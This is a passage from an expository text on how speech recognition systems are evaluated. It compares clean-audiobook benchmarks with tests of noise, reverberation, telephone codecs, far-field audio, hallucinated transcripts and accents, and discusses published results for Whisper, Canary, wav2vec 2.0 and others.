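Radford and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to training data. Some of what a network learns from LibriSpeech helps only on LibriSpeech, and testing on test-clean can't reveal this because test-clean comes from the same source. The researchers trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed web audio with many kinds of speakers, rooms and microphones, and used none of the training portions of the datasets in the comparison.

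Varied training data wasn't enough without a large quantity of it. When Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized Whisper model on samples of the same collection, its average WER on 12 English datasets was 30.5% with about 3,400 hours, 14.4% with about 13,600 hours and 9.9% with the full collection. Most of the improvement came from the early increases in data, and the final 12.5-fold increase lowered WER by only one percentage point.

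Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 differ in their design and method of training too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, came closer to doing so. They trained one network design, with 270 million parameters, on five public datasets separately and then on all five together. They tested the results on videos from social media, which their employer, Facebook, had collected and transcribed. The video test set had a clean, a noisy and an extreme part, and these are the results for the noisy part, without the help of a separate language model:

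| Training data | Hours | Test-clean WER, % | Noisy videos WER, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal articles | 81.5 | 32.7 | 73.1 |
| Common Voice | 693 | 36.3 | 70.5 |
| LibriSpeech | 960 | 2.7 | 37.6 |
| Telephone conversations | 2,300 | 14.4 | 33.8 |
| TED talks | 452 | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| All five together | 4,500 | 2.5 | 22.4 |
| All five, then more training with added noise and echo | 4,500 | 2.6 | 21.5 |

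The LibriSpeech model and the model trained on everything differ by 0.2 points on test-clean and by 15 points on the videos. Once the researchers added their best language models, both scored 2.0% on test-clean.

The amount of training data may not be the only reason the combined model beat the LibriSpeech model. The combined model had almost five times as much data, but the model trained on TED talks also beat the LibriSpeech model on the videos, with less than half the hours. The TED model did so despite making more than four times as many errors as the LibriSpeech model on test-clean. For a related result on dinner-party recordings, Likhomanenko and colleagues suggest that talks and conversations contain some of the noise and spontaneity that audiobooks lack. That explanation seems plausible here too.

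Shah and colleagues found that hours of training data had only a minor influence on robustness across their systems, and that the number of parameters mattered more. They present this as somewhat at odds with the prevailing view, citing Radford and colleagues and Likhomanenko and colleagues. The results conflict less than that suggests, because more hours of audiobooks are a poor substitute for a few hundred hours of other kinds of speech. Several of their systems learned from about 60,000 hours of audio and still did badly on accents and in meetings. For one widely used wav2vec 2.0 model, those hours came from LibriVox, the source of LibriSpeech, according to Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2022), in *ESB*, a paper on a benchmark that combines several datasets. Hours are also a poor guide for the smallest Whisper models, which had as much training audio as the largest one but too few parameters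 to make full use of it.

Likhomanenko and colleagues gave their combined model further training on one hour of transcribed videos, and its WER on the noisy ones fell from 22.4% to 19.2%, close to the 19.1% of a model trained from the start on 5,000 hours of such videos. A user who knows where a system fails may be able to fix it with a little data of the right kind, but can't find those failures from a test-clean score.

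### Practised machines and unpractised people

LibriSpeech-trained models can match or beat a person on LibriSpeech and still make about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the models having been trained on recordings similar to the LibriSpeech test recordings, which the person has not.

A person's score on a clean-speech test measures how well a lifetime of ordinary listening carries over to a new task, while the score of a model trained on 960 hours of examples measures how well it learned that task. A person and a model with the same score therefore shouldn't be expected to do equally well on other speech.

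Whisper was not trained on the datasets used to test it, which makes comparing it with humans fairer. Radford and colleagues plotted error on LibriSpeech against average error on other datasets, and their estimated curve for the Whisper models passed within the 95% confidence interval for the human. The human data came from only one person, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. The argument about prior training on a benchmark doesn't depend on this comparison, and it applies to any system whose developers used the benchmark's own training portion.

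### The case for the clean score

Clean scores predict results on other speech much better when they differ more than they do in the pairs of systems above. The researchers chose those pairs because their clean scores were nearly equal, and nearly equal scores can't show which system will do better on other speech.

Across the seven models in the table of training data, WER on test-clean and WER on noisy videos have an *r*² of about 0.89, meaning that a straight line fitted to the first accounts for about 89% of the variation in the second. The models trained on Wall Street Journal articles and Common Voice had very high error rates on both, and the two combined models had the lowest on both, so a buyer could have used test-clean to narrow the list to the better models. But most of that 0.89 comes from the Wall Street Journal and Common Voice models. The three models that scored between 2.5%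 and 2.7% on test-clean had error rates ranging from 21.5% to 37.6% on the videos.

Likhomanenko and colleagues did a similar calculation with more versions of their models, with and without language models. The TED talk test set was the best single predictor of errors on the videos, with an *r*² of 0.9, and Common Voice was the worst, with 0.2. They then ran a lasso regression on all the public test sets at once. It gave TED talks a clearly positive weight and test-clean a weight of zero, and the researchers conclude that test-clean is among the poorest predictors. The result doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the lasso drops any predictor that adds little to the ones it keeps. Test-clean could get a zero weight and still be a decent predictor on its own. The regression also used only six models, fewer than the number of test sets, and the researchers say a larger study is needed.

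Another disputed case comes from Gandhi and colleagues. They tested five systems on eight English datasets, and report that LibriSpeech results "do not correlate" with the overall score. By the ordinary meaning of the word, they do. The two best systems on test-clean were also the two best overall, the worst was the worst, and the rank correlation between the two orders is +0.8. What their evidence does show is that the levels differ. The best WER on test-clean was 2.0%, while on several of the other sets no system got below 10%. (They also gave each system further training on every dataset before testing it, so their scores describe how well a design adapts and not how one finished model handles new speech.)

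Likhomanenko and colleagues concluded that average WER over a large enough set of benchmarks is a good proxy for performance on real-world data. Their main evidence is that the combined models, which had by far the lowest averages, also did best on the videos among the models trained on public data. There is little evidence that the average supports finer predictions. Over the same seven models, *r*² between the average and the error rate on noisy videos is about 0.85, slightly below the figure for test-clean alone. One reason is that every average includes the test set belonging to the model's own training data, which makes the model look better than it is. An average over sets that no system has trained on should work better. In any case, it makes sense to follow the researchers' advice to report results on several public datasets, including TED-LIUM.

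### Speech Robust Bench

Testing on other datasets shows that a system fails without showing why. If a recogniser does badly on Common Voice, the cause might be cheap microphones, background noise or accents, and the recordings don't come with labels that would settle it. Shah and colleagues built Speech Robust Bench to separate such causes. It has 114 test scenarios, mostly made by altering clean recordings in one known way at a time:

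| Category | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Clean speech | LibriSpeech test-clean, TED talks and Spanish audiobooks |
| Social gatherings | Real dinner parties and meetings, recorded with near and distant microphones |
| Variation in speech | Clear recordings of accented speakers, and computer-generated voices |
| Surroundings | Added background noise, echo and the acoustics of different rooms |
| Digital processing | Filters, resampling, changes of speed and pitch, musical effects, white noise |
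| Attacks | Small changes to the audio, computed from the model itself to cause errors |

Their basic measure is WER degradation, the WER in the harder condition minus the WER on clean speech:

$$\mathrm{WERD} = \mathrm{WER}_{\text{scenario}} - \mathrm{WER}_{\text{clean}}$$

The comparison is exact for altered recordings, because the same people speak the same words in both versions. Recordings of dinner parties, meetings and accented speakers have no clean version, so Shah and colleagues subtract the WER on LibriSpeech (or on the Spanish audiobooks) from the WER on these. The difference therefore includes everything that distinguishes a dinner party from an audiobook, such as vocabulary and people talking over one another.

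A few very hard scenarios could dominate an average over all 114, so the researchers divide each rise in WER by an estimate of how much the scenario harms sound quality. The estimate comes from two programs that predict human quality ratings, and is rescaled to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. It is about 18 for a light bass boost and about 101 for the heaviest white noise. The same rise in WER therefore counts more than five times as much for the bass boost, on the reasoning that failure is more serious when the sound is only mildly degraded. This is sensible for ranking systems, but the normalised figures are no longer shares of words. For attacks, the researchers use the plain difference in WER because each model receives different altered audio.

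Degradation also doesn't account for a system's error rate on clean speech. If one recogniser's word error rate (WER) rises from 2% to 8% and another's from 6% to 10%, the first has degraded more but still makes fewer errors. A buyer also needs the WER in the harder condition.

### Accuracy and robustness across systems

Shah and colleagues plotted clean WER against degradation for all their English systems. More accurate systems tended to be more robust to both ordinary disturbances and attacks, though the relation was much weaker for attacks. This is the broadest evidence here that clean WER gives some indication of robustness.

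Their main table covers nine of the English systems. The "clean" column in it is an average of test-clean and TED talks, so the test-clean figures stand separately here:

| System | Test-clean WER, % | Clean WER, both sets, % | Ordinary disturbances, normalised degradation | Attacks on single recordings, degradation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 1.6 | 5.9 | 15.0 | 69.1 |
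| Canary 1B | 1.7 | 6.0 | 17.5 | 61.7 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 2.0 | 6.0 | 15.9 | 71.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | 1.8 | 7.7 | 33.5 | 41.0 |
| Whisper Medium | 3.9 | 7.9 | 15.4 | 56.6 |
| Whisper Large V2 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 53.6 |
| HuBERT XL | 2.1 | 8.4 | 33.5 | 36.8 |
| Whisper Base | 5.9 | 9.6 | 33.6 | 88.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 3.0 | 9.7 | 42.4 | 31.1 |

(Parakeet, like Canary, comes from NVIDIA.)

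A rank correlation shows how far two columns put the systems in the same order. Rank the nine systems from lowest to highest in each column, let *d* be the difference between a system's two ranks, and with *n* systems compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are reversed. Tied systems share the average of their ranks, which makes the formula slightly inexact. For clean WER and ordinary disturbances, the squared differences add up to 45, so ρ = 1 − 270/720, about +0.6. For clean WER and attacks, they add up to 173.5, so ρ is about −0.45. Among these nine systems, those with better clean scores usually held up better under ordinary disturbances and worse under attack.

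The negative figure may not contradict the weak positive relation that Shah and colleagues found, because they left small and less accurate systems out of this table but kept them in the wider analysis. Removing the poor systems narrows the range of clean scores, and a weak relation over the full range can easily vanish or reverse within a narrow part of it. Fifteen systems, including several poor ones, have results for attacks on LibriSpeech recordings, and among them the rank correlation between test-clean WER and degradation under attack is about +0.3. With nine systems, a correlation has to reach roughly ±0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so neither +0.6 nor −0.45 is firm. These correlations are not good grounds for concluding that accuracy makes systems easier to attack, or for choosing a system for its resistance to attack because it has a good clean score.

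Much of the clean score's predictive value in this table comes from adding a second dataset. With test-clean alone instead of the two-set average, the correlation with results under ordinary disturbances falls from about +0.6 to about +0.2, and the correlation with results under attacks goes to almost exactly zero. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 do very well on test-clean because they were trained on LibriSpeech, but they lose most of that advantage on TED talks.

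A model that resists one kind of attack may not resist another. For each model, Shah and colleagues also computed a single sound meant to disrupt any recording. This attack degraded Whisper Base the least of the nine models, by 2.7 points, and wav2vec 2.0 Large the most, by 16.6. When attacks were tailored to each recording, Whisper Base did worst and wav2vec 2.0 Large did best.

### Canary, first and fifth

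When Shah and colleagues ran their tests, Canary ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard and Whisper Large V2 ranked tenth. On Speech Robust Bench, Whisper came first for ordinary disturbances and Canary came fifth. Canary lost far more accuracy than the two larger Whisper models when the researchers added echo or real room acoustics, or changed the speed or pitch of the voice.

Shah and colleagues take this to mean that their benchmark is more rigorous. It may be, but the two rankings measure different things. The leaderboard ranks systems by total errors on real recordings, and Speech Robust Bench ranks them by the increase in errors, mostly under artificial changes. Someone transcribing earnings calls can reasonably prefer Canary and not care how it handles a voice shifted up by half an octave, while a maker of smart speakers should worry about the echo.

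Canary had the best clean score of the Spanish systems, with a WER of 3.2% against 5.8% for Whisper Large V2, but it did far worse on accented Spanish. Whisper's WER rose by 2 points and Canary's by 205. Canary's WER must therefore have been above 200%, so it inserted more words than the speakers said. Shah and colleagues don't explain what went wrong. The cause could be a single fault, such as endless repetition in some clips, rather than a general inability to recognize the accents. Little else in Canary's results pointed to this problem, since it performed close to Whisper on accented English and handled most other disturbances in Spanish well.

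Differences in error rate between groups of speakers transfer just as badly from one dataset to another. Shah and colleagues compared the error rates for women and men using the logarithm of their ratio. On average, the systems made more errors for women on LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks, but more for men on the other three English sets, which were TED talks, Common Voice and AMI.

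## Noise, rooms, telephone lines and silence

A volunteer who reads a novel close to a microphone records almost nothing but speech. In a kitchen, a car or a call centre, the microphone also picks up other sounds and echoes of the speech, and the equipment can degrade the signal. Each of these problems removes different information, so a system that handles one can fail on another.

### What each condition does to the signal

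One formula covers noise and rooms. Let *s* be the speech, *n* the noise at the microphone, and *h* what the microphone would pick up from a single sharp click made where the speaker stands. The recording is then

$$y(t) = \sum_k h(k)\, s(t-k) + n(t)$$

The sum (a convolution) combines copies of the speech, each delayed by *k* samples and scaled by *h*(*k*). The direct sound arrives first, followed by reflections from the table, the walls and the ceiling.

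Noise masks speech wherever it is stronger than the speech. It masks quiet consonants first, while loud vowels usually stay audible. This matters because words such as "fin" and "tin" differ only in a consonant. Two noises with the same SNR can mask different sounds. Traffic noise has most of its energy at low frequencies and leaves an "s" fairly clear, while white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, covers it. Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, tested recognisers with white noise and with recordings from offices, cafés and traffic. They also estimated how much of the speech stayed audible under each noise, since a recogniser can't be expected to identify a word that the noise has covered completely. Larger models were generally more robust. The models were also more stable on Italian and German than on English, perhaps because Italian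 and German have more regular spelling.

Reverberation is the late part of the sum. Acousticians describe a room by its reverberation time, or RT60, the time that a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. After *t* seconds, an echo has therefore faded by about

$$60 \times \frac{t}{\mathrm{RT}_{60}} \ \text{dB}$$

Suppose a vowel ends and a consonant 15 dB weaker follows a tenth of a second later. In a room with sound-absorbing panels and an RT60 of 0.3 seconds, the echo of the vowel has faded by 20 dB, so the consonant stands out. With bare brick walls and an RT60 of 0.9 seconds, the echo has faded by less than 7 dB and buries the consonant. (This assumes a microphone far enough away that the echo starts at about the level of the vowel.)

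Distance makes reverberation worse. The direct sound loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, while the echoes are about equally loud throughout the room. At four metres the direct sound is 12 dB weaker than at one metre, and the echoes may dominate.

Older telephone systems take 8,000 samples a second, which can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 Hz. Much of the energy in consonants is above that, which is why people spell out their surnames on the phone. The codec, which compresses the call, then distorts what remains. Clipping happens when a sound is too loud for the recording equipment, which flattens the peaks at the highest level it can record. This removes the peaks' original shape and adds frequencies that weren't in the voice.

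People can understand much of the speech they hear through noise, echo or a telephone line, so lost information can't fully explain why a recogniser fails in these conditions. Training adjusts a network to use whatever cues work on the training recordings. In clean audiobooks, a burst of high-frequency energy reliably signals an "s", and nothing in training discourages the network from depending on it. A telephone line removes that cue, and training may not have required the network to learn the weaker ones that remain. In an echoing room, the end of the previous vowel fills the short silence before a "t", a pattern that may not occur in the training data.

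Removing noise from a recording before transcribing it can make the transcript less accurate. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) compared recognition of noisy speech with recognition of the same kind of speech after enhancement (noise removal by software). Whisper and NVIDIA's Parakeet transcribed the untouched noisy recordings more accurately than any of the enhanced ones. The paper's explanation is that the models' training data probably contained plenty of noise but little speech with the distortions that enhancement leaves. That is plausible but incomplete, because the human annotators also did worse on the enhanced speech, which suggests that enhancement removes some of the speech along with the noise.

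### Error curves that cross

Noise raises some systems' WER more than others', so a ranking based on clean speech may not hold in noise. One of the clearer examples comes from the original Whisper paper. Radford and colleagues added either white noise or noise from a crowded pub to LibriSpeech's test-clean recordings, at a range of levels. They compared Whisper with 14 models whose training data included LibriSpeech, two of them NVIDIA models trained on a mixture of datasets.

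At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, where the noise is faint, many of these models made fewer errors than Whisper, and the NVIDIA models were the best. As the noise grew, all of them lost accuracy faster than Whisper. In pub noise, Whisper had the lowest WER once the ratio fell below 10 dB. The model that came second in faint noise was trained on transcripts from LibriSpeech only, and it lost accuracy even faster than the NVIDIA models. OpenAI ran this test on its own product, but the choice of recordings favoured the rivals.

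When two curves cross, the better choice depends on how often the noise occurs. Suppose system A has a WER of 2% in quiet and 30% in noise, and system B has 3% and 20%. If a share *p* of the words is spoken in noise, A makes fewer errors only as long as

$$2(1-p) + 30p < 3(1-p) + 20p$$

which works out to *p* < 1/11. B is the better system for anyone whose users speak in noise more than about 9% of the time, although it makes half as many errors again on the clean test.

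Rankings still change in this way with newer systems. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared models that take audio directly, including Google's Gemini, with pipelines that pass a Whisper transcript to a language model. It measured task accuracy rather than WER. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is favourable or unfavourable, Gemini scored 90.4% on clean speech, two points ahead of one pipeline. With several other voices talking in the background at 0 dB (as loud as the speech itself), Gemini fell to 80.2%, 5.6 points behind the same pipeline.

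The noise level at which performance starts to fall also varies. *SQuTR* (2026), a benchmark of spoken search queries, found search results about as good at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB as on clean speech, with a sharp drop at 0 dB. But search can tolerate some wrong words, unlike a product that needs the exact words. In the same study, the smallest Whisper model combined with a search method that compares meanings beat the largest one combined with keyword search.

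### Newer models across a room

The best current benchmark for noise and distance together is *FFASR* (far-field automatic speech recognition), by Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026). They recorded 15 people reading sentences in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs nearly all echoes, and kept 889 recordings. They computed how these would sound in 14 furnished rooms, from living rooms to restaurants, with other sound sources present. The distance from speaker to microphone averaged about four metres. They keep the test audio private so that developers can't train on it.

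By September 2026 the researchers had tested 24 publicly released systems. These are the results for the leading 15, with the best and worst system in each row:

| Condition | Mean WER, % | Lowest, % | Highest, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no room | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| In a room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| In a room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| In a room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3 | 28.4 | 57.0 |

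The 15 systems' error rates are within 1.6 points of one another when the speaker is close to the microphone, but spread across almost 29 points in the noisiest condition. Compressed versions of Whisper and the smallest Canary models did about as well as the others at close range but had the highest error rates in heavy noise. A developer who shrinks a model and tests it only on clean speech could easily conclude that compression had not reduced its accuracy.

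Saini and colleagues designed the benchmark so that each condition changes one thing. That holds approximately for the three noise levels, but the first step in the table, from 4.4% to 10.1%, adds a room, distance, other sounds and microphone hiss at once. They also count echoes of the speaker's voice as speech when calculating SNR, so two recordings at 10 dB can differ greatly in how blurred the speech is.

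They also simulated people who move while talking. This added 1.3 points to the mean WER at the highest SNR, 2.7 in the middle range and 2.2 at the lowest. The researchers had expected the effect to keep growing with the noise. They suggest that in heavy noise most of the vulnerable words are already wrong, so movement causes fewer additional errors. The 95% intervals for all three increases exclude zero, but they reflect the variation between systems and not the chance involved in choosing 15 speakers, which matters more to someone with different users.

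Reverberation alone does less harm. Goswami (2026), in *RIR-Mega-Speech*, played LibriSpeech recordings through about 5,000 simulated rooms and gave 1,500 of the recordings to Whisper Small, both clean and with the echo. WER rose from 5.2% to 7.7%. It was about 6% in rooms with an RT60 of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and about 10% in rooms with an RT60 of 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. The errors were concentrated in rooms with a long echo and weak direct sound. Adding white noise at 10 to 15 dB to 500 of the echoing recordings, after evening out their loudness, raised WER from 8% to 31%. Goswami did not test that noise without the echo, so the experiment can't show whether noise and echo together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

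### WildASR

All these tests use people reading aloud. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, a paper from the company Boson AI, also tested conversation. Their benchmark, WildASR, covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and changes one factor at a time: the acoustic conditions, who is speaking (where results for children were much worse than for adults), or the form of the speech. Every recording starts from a real human voice. For the acoustic part, the researchers took read sentences from FLEURS and conversations from a collection called MagicData, and altered each one in several ways:

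- Reverberation, with an RT60 of 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds.
- Far-field audio, with a fixed simulated room and the microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres away.
- Two telephone codecs, G.711 (landlines and internet calls) and GSM (older mobile phones).
- Noise gaps, meaning three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, inserted between stretches of speech.
- Clipping, which flattened the top 40% of the amplitude values.

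They ran seven systems: Whisper Large V3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Nova 2 and Scribe V1. Several of these have since been superseded. The English results below give the mean over the seven for both kinds of speech and, for read speech, also the median and the worst system:

| Condition | Read speech, mean WER % | Median, % | Worst system, % | Conversation, mean WER % |
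|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.1 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 19.9 |
| Reverberation | 9.5 | 5.1 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| Far-field | 15.8 | 6.5 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| Telephone, G.711 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 48.3 | 20.5 |
| Telephone, GSM | 5.2 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 22.9 |
| Noise gaps | 6.7 | 5.5 | 11.3 | 87.6 |
| Clipping | 15.6 | 8.5 | 60.4 | 30.6 |

The mean error rates for read English are misleading on their own, because the typical system held up reasonably well and in most conditions one system did far worse than the rest. The far-field mean of 15.8% comes largely from Nova 2, which got 71% of the words wrong, while the other six systems were between 5.1% and 8.9%. Nova 2 also accounts for most of the increase under reverberation and clipping, and Qwen2-Audio for most of it under G.711. Nova 2 had the highest error rate on the unaltered recordings, at 6.0%, but Qwen2-Audio had 5.8% and rose only to 8.9% in far-field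 audio. Nobody could have predicted such different far-field results from their clean scores.

Qwen2-Audio's WER was 48.3% with the G.711 codec and 8.8% with GSM, although both discard the same high frequencies. Something about G.711's particular distortion, rather than the missing frequencies, must therefore cause the high error rate. In Chinese, the same system did slightly better with G.711 than without it.

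Robustness in one language often did not carry over to another. Far-field audio added about 3 points to Qwen2-Audio's error rate in English and 1 point in Chinese, but 29 in Japanese and 44 in Korean. Tay and colleagues count wrong characters instead of wrong words for these three Asian languages. Nova 2's error rate rose more in English (65 points) than in Japanese (12.5).

Unaltered conversational speech had a mean WER of 19.9%, higher than the mean for read speech under any of the distortions. Noise gaps add at most two seconds of noise to a recording and hardly affected read speech, but they raised the conversational mean to 87.6%. The Japanese and Korean means rose from below 20% to about 140%, while the Chinese mean rose only from 14.6% to 24.9%. A single system with a very high WER can inflate these means, but the failure wasn't limited to weak systems. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.8% on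 clean read speech across the four languages and 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps.

To check that the recordings were still intelligible, the researchers asked people to transcribe samples in random order. The transcribers' error rate averaged 4.7%, so the audio is unlikely to have been too damaged to understand. But that figure is an average for the benchmark, so it doesn't show how well people would transcribe a speaker 16 metres away.

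An average over recordings can hide failures too. Tay and colleagues plotted Qwen2-Audio's overall WER on read speech as reverberation increased, along with the 90th percentile, the WER that the worst tenth of recordings exceed. The overall WER grew gradually while the 90th percentile rose faster, which means the extra errors were concentrated in a minority of recordings.

In a made-up example, 95 of 100 equally long recordings have a WER of 3% and the other five have a WER of 50%. The mean is about 5% and the 90th percentile is 3%. In a room with more echo, 15 recordings have a WER of 50% and the rest stay at 3%. The mean rises to about 10%, which might still seem tolerable, but the 90th percentile rises to 50%. For a voice assistant, the 90th percentile is closer to what users notice, because a request with half its words wrong is useless, while one slightly wrong word in each of several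 requests may do no harm.

The researchers propose finding the "elbow", the amount of distortion at which the 90th percentile starts to climb steeply. Beyond that point, the product would ask the user to repeat or give no answer. They demonstrated the method with one model and one kind of distortion. Their example also shows a weakness, since the 90th percentile did not reflect the failures while they affected only five recordings in 100. Where a rare failure has serious consequences, an evaluator would need the 99th percentile and enough recordings to estimate it.

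### Simulated and recorded rooms

FFASR, WildASR and Goswami's experiment all use simulated acoustics. This lets a tester change the room while keeping the speaker and the words the same, but the results are useful only if a simulated office affects a recogniser the way a real one does.

Saini and colleagues compared measured and simulated room acoustics in one office, which they tested with bare brick walls, with furniture, and with absorbing panels. They measured how the room responded to sound between 44 pairs of positions, simulated the same responses, and applied both sets to the same speech. For the 15 leading systems, the mean WER was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. The average absolute difference per system was 1.7 points, but for fragile systems it reached 12.7 points. A simulation can therefore be accurate enough to compare good systems and still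 give a misleading error rate for a bad one.

The real office was slightly harder than the simulation. The researchers describe the remaining difference as roughly random, but its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 1.9 points, which excludes zero. This bias is small compared with the gap between the systems, which ranged from 20% to 45% with the measured responses. Seven of the eight researchers work for Treble Technologies, whose simulator they used. In its announcement of the benchmark, Treble Technologies (2026) describes its business as acoustic simulation and synthetic audio data, so it gains if customers trust simulations. Anyone can add scores by submitting a model through the company's *ASR leaderboard*, but checking the simulation itself would require other people to take measurements in other rooms.

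WildASR simulates rooms with a simpler method that treats sound as rays bouncing off flat walls. Saini and colleagues point out that this ignores how sound bends around objects and how low frequencies build up in a room. WildASR's far-field results are therefore more reliable as evidence that some systems are fragile than as estimates of the exact WER at eight metres.

Even the speech used with the measured office was recorded in the anechoic chamber, so it doesn't reflect how people in a noisy room talk louder, change their pitch and turn their heads. Real recordings include these changes, but they make it harder to separate the causes of errors. In the AMI meetings, headsets and a distant microphone recorded the same conversations. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper's WER was more than twice as high through the distant microphone. Part of that increase comes from people talking over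 each other, because the distant microphone picks up everyone at once.

Simulating the voice is riskier than simulating the room. Tay and colleagues report that Whisper Large V3 had a WER of 3.7% on computer-generated child speech and 21.7% on speech from real children. They think the artificial voices lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation of real ones.

### Text that nobody said

Noise can also lead a recogniser to produce fluent text that nobody said, which researchers call hallucination. It follows from how the decoder works. For audio *A*, a system like Whisper gives a text of *T* words the probability

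$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid A) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, A)$$

If the audio is clear, it determines each word $w_t$ (strictly, each piece of a word). If it is noise or silence, it hardly narrows the choice, and the probability of each word approaches $P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$, which is what an ordinary language model uses to continue a text. The output can then be grammatical but unrelated to the recording.

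Radford and colleagues found during development that early Whisper models added speakers' names to transcripts, because many transcripts on the web include them. The names were plausible but almost always wrong, since a few seconds of audio rarely reveal who is talking. The researchers fixed this with further training on transcripts without names. They also trained Whisper to output a special marker for segments without speech, though they used only a sample of such segments.

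Repetition is another form of invented text. Once a phrase is in the transcript, it becomes more likely to recur, and when the audio provides little information, the decoder may keep repeating it indefinitely. For long recordings, Radford and colleagues found it crucial to detect repetitive output and vary the decoding when it appeared. *Sommelier* (2026), a paper on preparing conversations as training data, describes Whisper writing "Yeah" three times where the speaker had gone on to mention a big decision. Canary transcribed the sentence correctly, and a vote among Whisper, Canary and Parakeet corrected the error, because separate models are unlikely to invent the same words. Voting lowered WER from 6.26% to 3.92% on the paper's test recordings, although much of that gain may come from correcting ordinary errors, and running three models takes more computation.

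Invented text is also the usual reason for a WER above 100%, because everything beyond 100% must be insertions. In FFASR's noisiest condition, Whisper Tiny had a WER of 137% and Whisper Base 117%, although both score below 10% on clean speech. Whisper Tiny therefore added at least 37 words for every 100 that people said. Saini and colleagues found repeated phrases and made-up sentences in the outputs where the audio was faint or contained only noise. By the same reasoning, the Japanese and Korean averages of about 140% in WildASR's noise-gap test must include many inserted characters. The English figure of 87.6% is possible without any insertions, though it probably includes many.

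A decoder's knowledge of language can also help when audio is degraded. *Too Good to Be True* also tested CTC models, which label each slice of audio without using the text so far. These lost more accuracy in degraded conditions than Whisper and Parakeet, which even beat the paper's human annotators. A model that can guess a masked word from its context will usually guess right when most of the sentence is audible, but the same ability does harm when the audio contains no sentence.

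Very short or cut-off speech gives the decoder little to work with even in good acoustic conditions. Tay and colleagues collected utterances of fewer than six words, and others that they had cut off in mid-sentence or mid-word. Besides WER they calculated a hallucination error rate, which is meant to capture errors that change the meaning. In English:

| System | Short utterances, WER % | Hallucination rate, % | Cut-off speech, WER % | Hallucination rate, % |
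|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 38.7 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 12.4 |
| Whisper Large V3 | 39.8 | 21.4 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.7 | 23.3 | 13.0 | 6.1 |
| Nova 2 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 13.5 | 7.8 |
| Scribe V1 | 57.2 | 38.5 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4 | 35.4 | 15.3 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.9 | 27.3 | 10.6 | 6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro had a WER of 2.8% on read English sentences, matching the best of the seven systems, but the worst WER on short utterances. One system, given a recording of someone saying "so Putin took the", added 16 more words about Putin and the West, for a WER of 400%. Another, given a recording of "yeah", output an apology for being unable to listen to audio. Such replies come from systems built on general-purpose language models, which may treat a recording as a message to answer.

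Error rates and hallucination rates can differ widely. On Japanese short utterances, Whisper had a character error rate of 154% and a hallucination rate of 9.4%. On speech that mixed Chinese with other languages, Nova 2 had an error rate of 33.7% and a hallucination rate of 68.4%. The researchers reported hallucination rates only for short, cut-off and mixed-language speech. They did not report them for the noise gaps, which they had included because earlier research on Whisper linked hallucination to long stretches without speech.

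Many products try to avoid the problem with a voice activity detector, software that passes on only the parts of a recording that seem to contain speech. If the detector stops too early, it cuts people off, which can also cause the recognizer to invent an ending. For example, if a user is cut off after saying "delete" and the recognizer outputs "delete all", the assistant shouldn't act on it.

WER is undefined for a recording without speech, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference, which is zero. A test of silence needs a different measure, such as the number of words the system produces per minute of audio without speech. The correct count is zero, and test-clean scores provide no evidence of whether a system achieves it, because every clip in that set contains someone reading.

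## Accents, dialects and speaker groups

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect has its own grammar and vocabulary as well as its own pronunciation. An engineer who learned English in Seoul may choose the same words as a colleague from Ohio but pronounce them with a Korean accent. Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect in which "she be working" means she usually works and "he a pastor" means he is a pastor. Either kind of difference can cause recognition errors even in a recording with no noise or echo.

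### How a clear recording leads to a wrong word

The older recognisers, with their separate acoustic and language models, are the easiest to reason about. For audio *A*, they chose the text *W* with the highest value of

$$P(W \mid A) \propto P(A \mid W)\, P(W)$$

The first factor on the right comes from the acoustic model and is the probability that someone who says *W* would sound like this. The second comes from the language model and is the probability that anyone would say *W*.

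Some Americans pronounce "pen" like "pin". Suppose one of them says "I need a pen to sign this" to a recogniser trained on speakers who pronounce the two words differently. The acoustic model might rate the sound as nine times more probable for "pin" than for "pen". If the language model rates "pen" as 50 times more probable than "pin" in that sentence, the combined odds favour "pen" by about 5.6 to 1, and the recogniser still outputs the right word. In a list of unconnected words, the language model rates the two as equally probable, so the recogniser outputs "pin".

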